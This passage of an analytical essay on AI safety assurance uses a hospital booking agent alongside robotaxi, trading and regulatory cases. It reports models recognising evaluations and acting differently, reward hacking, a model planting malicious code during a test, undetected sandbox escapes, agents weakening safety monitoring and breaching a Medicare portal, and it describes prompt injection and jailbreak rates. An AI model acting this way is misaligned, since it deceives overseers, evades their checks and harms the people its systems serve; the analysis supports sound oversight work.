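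Upstream tests resemble the car industry practice, allowed by ISO 26262, of analysing a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The York team has found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car may have one motor on the rear axle, one at each wheel or some mixture, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing a real design. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

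McDermid and colleagues see SOTIF's concerns in upstream work, because developers examine what a model does when it functions normally rather than look for broken parts. In a safety case, a developer can argue that its model could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. McDermid and colleagues call the analogy with SOTIF obvious.

To connect the two kinds of work, McDermid and colleagues suggest turning general weaknesses of AI models into prompts for analysing a particular service. One such weakness is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured. The hospital could ask how this might happen in its own inbox. For example, an agent judged by how many messages it closes may close some without dealing with them. Engineers in the chemical industry have long used similar prompts, such as "not provided when intended" and "provided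 when not intended". McDermid and colleagues describe their version for general-purpose AI as speculative and in need of research.

They also point out that in upstream tests, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) often succeed tens of per cent of the time, whereas traditional targets for dangerous failures are at most one per million operations or hours. They add that the importance of this gap depends on context. A jailbreak that makes the hospital's agent send out another patient's records is a serious breach, while one that makes it write a rude poem is only embarrassing.

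The York group proposes joining the two sides with the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". McDermid and colleagues sketch how it divides a safety case into connected parts. An ethical argument covers matters such as privacy, fairness and who bears the risk. Beneath it, a system argument covers the hazards of the whole service and their controls, including human oversight. Arguments about the AI models support the system argument, and differ between models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models.

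For the hospital, the system argument would cover the nurse, the staffed inbox and the rule about chest pain. The argument about the general-purpose model would rest largely on the developer's tests, which the hospital cannot repeat in full. Separating the two arguments shows who must supply each piece of evidence, but it doesn't strengthen the developer's evidence. If the argument about the model is weak, the hospital must rely more on its own controls.

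Those controls may share the model's weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so a second AI agent checking the first may miss the same chest pain.

They would divide regulation in a similar way. Existing regulators would judge AI deployments in their own sectors, and a national AI regulator would watch for failures that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every kind of transport failing in the same way at the same time.

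### What counts as safe enough?

The hospital can borrow one of ISO's criteria, that a new system be at least as safe as existing ones. Nurses could reread last year's messages and count how often the booking staff left an urgent one waiting. If the staff overlooked four in 1,000, the agent should overlook no more than that. The hospital should also check that the agent does not do much worse for particular patients, such as those who write in a second language.

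A developer has no comparable figure for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, calls at one level for a safety case that keeps incidents below a prescribed number. They object that any number above zero seems highly undesirable when the harms are this severe. Instead, they suggest counting an incident each time a safeguard has to act. If several safeguards would all have to fail before anyone was harmed, a target for these lesser incidents could keep the overall risk acceptable.

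ISO's limit on unintended braking is also a proxy for a limit on injuries, but a carmaker can use field data to link unintended braking to injuries. To make a similar link, an AI developer would have to know how often one safeguard fails when another already has, and there have been too few catastrophes to calculate that.

### New versions and hostile messages

The hospital would also need 120 days of live use to meet its validation target, because a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 requires 3,000 messages about symptoms and it receives 25 a day. Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model in five months. The original launched on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, so a new version arrived about every 11 weeks on average. At that pace, the hospital would never finish the count if it always moved to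 the newest version.

It can avoid much of this delay by testing each new version on saved messages, which might take an afternoon. No carmaker can repeat 300 million miles of driving that quickly. But the test is limited, because the patients who wrote the messages cannot answer the new version's questions.

The hospital must also check which configuration was tested. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has more permissive ones. A test result for one may not hold for the other.

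ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, but developers of frontier models can't, because misuse in areas such as weapons and hacking is one of their main concerns. The exclusion would be awkward even for the hospital. Somebody could hide instructions in a message to make the agent reveal another patient's appointments, an attack known as prompt injection. A frightened patient may also write "ignore the waiting list and book me in today". The agent receives both messages through the same channel, and the hospital can't assign one to its security team and the other to its safety team until it knows who wrote them, so it needs a single analysis that covers both.

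### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A car's brakes work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a language model can sometimes detect from its input that it is being tested, and may then behave differently.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee such models were weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

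In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The report does not give the number of runs or identify the task. The figure also does not show how far this changed the model's behaviour, because a model that considers the question may still decide that the situation is real, or act the same way in either case.

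Other evidence suggests that it can change behaviour a good deal:

- In a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported experiments that altered a model's awareness of being tested. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it had the opposite effect.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.
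- Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity review transcripts from its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic gives little or no idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

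Testers cannot solve the problem just by reading a model's written reasoning, because Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put its awareness into words.

The effect on the hospital's validation target could be large. Suppose the agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and only the remaining runs show how it treats real patients. If it suspects a test in a share r of the runs, the hospital needs

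n = 3,000 / (1 − r)

messages to get 3,000 informative ones. At r = 0.96, n is 75,000. This is a pessimistic calculation, since suspicion may not change the agent's behaviour, and a booking request probably arouses less of it than AISI's test did. But the 3,000 messages that arouse no suspicion may also be the dullest ones, in which case even 75,000 would be too few.

A model can also behave worse because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it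 said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to have believed that nothing was real.

That advice seems sound for the hospital, whose agent may mistake a patient's strange but genuine message for a test question. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

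Testers have some remedies. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, where models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in the standard version. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings so they can detect awareness of being tested that the model does not express, and alter it during a test. The hospital has a simpler option, which is to let the agent draft answers to real messages while staff decide what to send. This at least removes the artificial clues a made-up message may contain.

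Under SOTIF, monitoring after release is supposed to catch what the tests missed. Some of AISI's figures cast doubt on how well this works for a frontier model. AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

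Searching the records later can fail too. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A second scan of about 481 million found all four and nothing else as serious. The hospital has far fewer records to search, but an overlooked message about chest pain can be harder to recognize than a break-in because the record looks like a successfully moved appointment.

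### Do developers' safety frameworks claim too much?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, examines five of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Their criticism of the frameworks does not depend on their view that a superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster.

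They compare a developer to someone walking into a minefield, who must avoid the mines a detector finds, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it still misses. The frameworks attempt the first and do less about the second. They largely omit the third, which corresponds to SOTIF's area 3. None of the five gives a numerical level of residual risk that the developer would accept, or a process for estimating one. The frameworks also allow too little for the chance that a test fails to reveal a dangerous capability.

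In its framework, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. In the same document, it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues, who use this as an example, argue that a poorly understood danger can be omitted only if there is some reason to think it small.

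Collman and colleagues give the companies credit in places. Anthropic looked for early signs of dangerous capabilities because it did not fully trust its tests, OpenAI acknowledged "unknown unknowns", and Google DeepMind included a section on models that might deceive their developers. But OpenAI planned to analyse new kinds of risk as they emerged, and Collman and colleagues want protection in place before then.

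SOTIF supports this part of their case, since carmakers have to address area 3 before release. It gives less support to their demand for numbers, because carmakers may also evaluate risk in words alone. The nuclear industry published numbers, which sometimes made it easier to leave out fallbacks. Collman and colleagues would answer that even a guessed number lets outsiders see and dispute what a developer believes. They are right, provided nobody mistakes the guess for a measurement.

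Anthropic's more recent documents address some of the criticism, although the company did not write them as a reply. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", based on four separate arguments. These draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Test recognition directly undermines the argument from tests of the current models, and perhaps also the argument from experience, if earlier models also behaved better when they suspected a test.

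The report also claims that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, and lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. This is a much fuller treatment of the unknown than Collman and colleagues found in 2025. But the report still relies on verbal judgements and doesn't state the point at which the residual risk would become too high.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, objects more to the method than to the results. He writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions have been good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but he disputes one decision about the automation of AI research. He also asks Anthropic to say what result would have crossed its higher threshold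 for biological risk. A limit fixed in advance would answer that question and stop a developer from changing it after seeing the results.

McDermid and colleagues would have a separate team present a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, with a regulator hearing both. This could work even where nobody can calculate a probability, but the opposing team needs to see the evidence, and at present developers largely decide who does. METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that METR worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access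 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), but AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release two months later.

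## What must an override do when the failure was not foreseen?

However well developers test a model, a hospital that uses it needs a way to stop it, limit it or take over from it. Installing a switch is easier than making the override work. A person or a separate mechanism has to notice trouble, decide to intervene, reach the control and act before the harm occurs, and the system has to end up in a state that people can tolerate. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the override works only about 59% of the time.

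Suppose an update makes the hospital's booking agent misread a phrase in referral notes and so cancel scans that patients still need, a failure nobody predicted.

| Step | What has to happen | How an unforeseen cause can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees that the cancellations are wrong | The alarm looks for known errors, and this isn't one |
| Decide | The shift manager chooses to halt the agent | No written rule covers the case, so the manager waits for advice |
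| Reach the control | The manager gets to the switch | The switch needs a password that only the day staff have |
| Act in time | The halt takes effect before patients miss scans | The agent works faster than anyone assumed |
| End in a tolerable state | Staff take over the inbox and restore the bookings | Nobody has a list of what the agent changed |

The first four steps share one time limit:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control + time to take effect < time until serious harm

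If the agent cancels a scan every two seconds and the four steps take 20 minutes, 600 patients lose their appointments. Staff who respond twice as fast would halve that number. A cap of 30 cancellations an hour would cut it to ten. Whoever sets the cap does not need to know why the agent might go wrong. But the cap could also block correct cancellations, and there may be hundreds of those on a day when snow closes a clinic.

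### Tempe: where 5.6 seconds went

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

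| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from the area where she had put her phone |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
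| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

To stop before an obstacle, a car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit it. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, so at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) the software had to start braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It recognised the emergency 0.2 seconds too late. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, which reduces the braking time needed to 1.1 seconds. An operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react would therefore have had to begin reacting about 2.6 seconds before impact. This operator looked up one second before impact, too late to stop the car even by reacting instantly.

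The first step took almost four-fifths of the time. The sensors detected the woman early enough, but Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings, so the software never classified her as one. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path afresh, often treating her as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions regardless of its classification. With those positions, software can detect that an object is moving into the car's lane without identifying it.

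Uber added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. But the company relied on the operator as its main safeguard in emergencies, and the software gave her no signal when one began. Once the second had passed, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake at full force if that would only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, might have helped.

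The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. The criticism of Uber is more useful to anyone designing an override, because a replacement operator would face the same long, uneventful drives.

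More recent figures suggest that this problem persists. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching. It had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a car hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Because the investigators studied crashes, the number does not show how often attentive drivers prevented one.

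People who supervise AI agents at a desk may face the same difficulty. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so this is not an error rate. But someone who approves nearly every request gets little practice at spotting one that should be refused.

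### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies have taken the human out of the car and put remote assistants in an operations centre, who help when the software is unsure. Koopman, who regards these assistants as essential to safety, lists four conditions for the arrangement to work:

- The car has to know when to ask, which is hard because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
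- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A person lying on the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer.
- The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, since the car usually cannot correct them. If an assistant says that a red light is green, the car may drive through it.

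On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later without waiting for help. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

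Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the vehicle moved out of traffic instead of staying put. The outside investigators found no hardware or software failure. In SOTIF's terms this was a functional insufficiency, and a safeguard that checked only for broken parts would not have caught it.

A check on the car's movement ended the dragging. The woman's trapped body made a wheel spin, the software registered the slip and switched to a degraded mode, and the car slowed to a stop. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check did not depend on recognising a person, and it limited the harm even though the software had misjudged the whole situation, but it came far too late to prevent serious injury.

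Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off quickly. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for a remote assistant, even if this annoys other drivers. That seems right, because a short wait usually does little harm and moving with someone under the car can be disastrous. But this depends on an assistant being available.

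He also thinks that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early, and that one could have prevented the dragging. A driver would have had to keep the car still after a loud and visible impact. People are likely to do much better at this than at the Tempe operator's task, which was to stay alert through a drive in which almost nothing happened. The Tempe operator's failure to help in time therefore doesn't show that a driver would have failed in the Cruise car.

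Cruise also had to decide whether to stop its whole fleet. By 3:45 the next morning, someone had posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. Cruise did not stop the fleet, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits on 24 October, and on 26 October the company paused all driverless operations. That day it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The review behind the estimate had taken about three weeks, so Cruise did not have the estimate when it chose to keep its cars on the road.

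Part of the delay arose because the remote assistants, who were contractors, had classified the crash as minor, and because staff abandoned the company's response playbook as "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice and a scripted handover between the people who see an incident and the people who can stop the fleet.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping a car is often safer for its passengers, but the stopped car can block other people. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department had recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. These incidents delayed and distracted crews, although nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person. Many safety targets would miss such cases because the car has not hit anything.

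On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that the cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual volume, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

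A modest surge in requests can produce long waits even if every assistant does an excellent job. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute. At 20 requests a minute they just keep up, but at 30 the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to disclose how many assistants it has for each car.

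Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars. Waymo also pointed out in a public statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

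That record shows that the cars usually coped, but not how long they blocked the road when they didn't. A three-minute stop and a 40-minute stop both count as resolved if the car then drives off. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of some of the effects. One robotaxi held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and a third was in the way at the substation where the power cut had started. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes that it cannot use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

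Emergency dispatchers had their own control, a telephone line to Waymo for first responders. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. The power cut had increased demand for both remote assistance and the hotline, so a common cause weakened both ways of getting a car moved. Firefighters can also move a car themselves, but only after trying hand signals and then speaking to the company through the car's external speaker.

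Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. Smart Cities Dive quotes Waymo as saying it told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. To halt a fleet, an operator needs somewhere to put the vehicles and a way to get them there while the roads are full.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars send fewer requests. Both should help in the next power cut. The alert is the more general of the two because it responds to a surge, but Waymo's description covers only requests about traffic lights, so a surge caused by smoke or flooding might not trigger it. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked San Francisco traffic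 again over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, this time after running out of charge.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Extra remote staff would shorten the wait for help, but only while the cars can connect to them. The December power cut in San Francisco knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could obstruct emergency crews after an earthquake.

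On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in live traffic in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. The cause seems to have been a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' rule to halt where they were, according to a commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). If so, the lost connection also cut off the people who could have restarted the cars.

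The company had not published the cause by September, and the police had given only a preliminary finding of a system failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). One passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an employee within seconds, opened the door and walked away, while another spent nearly two hours on an elevated road without effective help until traffic police arrived. The police reported no injuries, though the commentary mentions several rear-end collisions. The service stayed shut for about four months.

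A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require an automated car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself. The car would no longer depend on remote help in these cases, but it would rely more on software that had requested help because it could not handle the situation. It would therefore need a cautious action that works without a full understanding of the scene, such as creeping to the kerb.

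In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman explains that fleets are vulnerable to mass failures because cars with the same software tend to react alike to a strange event, while human drivers react in different ways. Even if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis handle the event correctly, 20 are stuck. He proposes a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco, modelled on the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies and joint exercises to test them. A rehearsal cannot include every disaster, but it can reveal problems that would matter in nearly all of them, such as a hotline that nobody answers.

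### Kill functions in financial markets

Financial regulators have longer experience with software that acts faster than people can follow. Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they connect to. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Article 16 requires their monitoring systems to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

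A companion regulation requires trading venues to have a kill function too, which they can use when a firm is technically unable to cancel its own orders. Because the venue runs this second kill function, a fault inside the firm is unlikely to disable both. People can use either one without knowing why the algorithm is misbehaving.

In 2012, the steps before the switch failed at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order. A technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, and an obsolete function on that server began sending orders continuously. On 1 August, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

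Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and people generally did not read them. The firm also had no adequate procedure for such an incident, so once trading began, its technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the obsolete function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

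Knight's team was trying to diagnose the fault before stopping the system. When the cause is unknown, it is usually better to stop the system first. If Knight's loss had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

A kill function like the EU's would not have reversed the trades already made. When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short. Someone still had to unwind those positions, just as the hospital's staff would have to restore the cancelled scans. The duty to link each order to its source helps with this work, because a firm can clean up much faster if it knows what its software did.

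The comparison with robotaxis has limits. A firm that stops trading for ten minutes loses some business while other firms can generally carry on, but a robotaxi stopped for that long may block an ambulance. "If in doubt, stop" is a good rule where stopping does little harm. Elsewhere, the designers have to work out in advance what a halted system will obstruct.

### What the law requires for AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on overrides. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The overseer should also be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

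Article 14 covers noticing a failure, acting on it and the system's final state, at least in principle, but it does not set a time limit or define a safe state for a given system. A hospital could meet the wording by adding a stop button and still have no list of the bookings its agent had left half-changed.

The article applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that triages emergency patients, but may not include an agent that only books appointments. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

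Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission gained enforcement powers a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market, and the Act also lets it request a withdrawal or recall. These powers give someone outside the company a way to stop a model's use in Europe, although the process relies on correspondence and legal procedure.

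The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, spells out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories agree not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary. They also accept deadlines for a first report to the EU's AI Office, counted from when they learn that their model was involved in an incident:

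| Type of serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a full shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

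SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition keeps trivial errors out of reports to the state, but it also excludes many near misses, which are often the first sign of a failure nobody predicted.

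### What developers promise, and how long they take to tell

The developers' frameworks deal more with holding a model back than with stopping one that has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 calls for halting further development if a model reaches the "critical" level of a dangerous capability before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to replacing a deployed model with a less capable one if the model crossed a capability threshold and the company could not adequately reduce the risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made its commitment to delay development depend partly on its position relative to competitors.

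Such commitments are harder to abandon under pressure than unwritten ones, but they cover capabilities named in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model caused harm in a way not on the list, the framework would give the people on duty little guidance about whether to withdraw the model. Like Knight's engineers, they would have to decide with the system still running and no procedure to follow.

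Noticing a failure is also less certain than the frameworks assume. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported that month. An override needs at least one source of warning that the system cannot alter, such as records kept by another organisation or complaints from the people affected.

People outside the company may also need to act, but they can't until someone tells them about the failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

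Those two judgements are compatible. Even if little harm resulted, the government spent about three months unable to check its records, warn patients or close the portal. It would have been unable to do these things for just as long if the breach had been more damaging.

The European and Californian deadlines might not have shortened this delay. An intrusion that injured nobody would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, and a report to the EU's AI Office would not automatically reach Canberra. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns of its model's part in it. Anthropic took about seven months to identify a break-in by one of its models, and no deadline would have been running during that time. A rule that also required developers to search their records at fixed intervals would address the delay before discovery.

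Withdrawing a frontier model poses the same problem as the stranded robotaxis, on a larger scale. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Switching off the model would halt every service built on it, so the developer's staff would have to weigh a danger they do not yet understand against the certain disruption of hospitals, banks and public offices. They would probably hesitate longer if those customers had no other way to work.

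## How can people get out of an AI system, or carry on without it?

If the hospital halts its booking agent, patients will still send the usual 500 messages a day, including 25 about symptoms. At three minutes each, answering them takes 25 hours of staff time a day, and the hospital may no longer employ the people who used to do it. The halt stops the agent from cancelling more scans, but someone still has to book scans and alert a nurse when a patient reports chest pain.

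With less work, one person could deal with the worst of the danger by skimming the messages for symptoms every day and leaving routine bookings for later. Skimming 500 messages at 20 seconds each takes less than three hours. This works only if that person can open the inbox without the agent, knows which symptoms are urgent and can reach a nurse.

Egress takes several forms, and they protect different people.

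| Kind of egress | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical exit | A passenger opens the door of a stalled robotaxi | The door needs electricity |
| Return to an earlier version | The hospital goes back to last month's model | The developer has withdrawn that model |
| Manual operation | Staff answer the inbox themselves | Nobody remembers the booking rules |
| Change of supplier | The hospital runs its agent on another company's model | Both companies rely on the same network provider |
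| Recovery of data | The hospital has its own list of every booking | The only complete list sits inside the halted service |
| Recourse | A patient who never chose the agent gets a person to restore a cancelled scan | The patient does not know that an agent cancelled it |

### Car doors that need electricity

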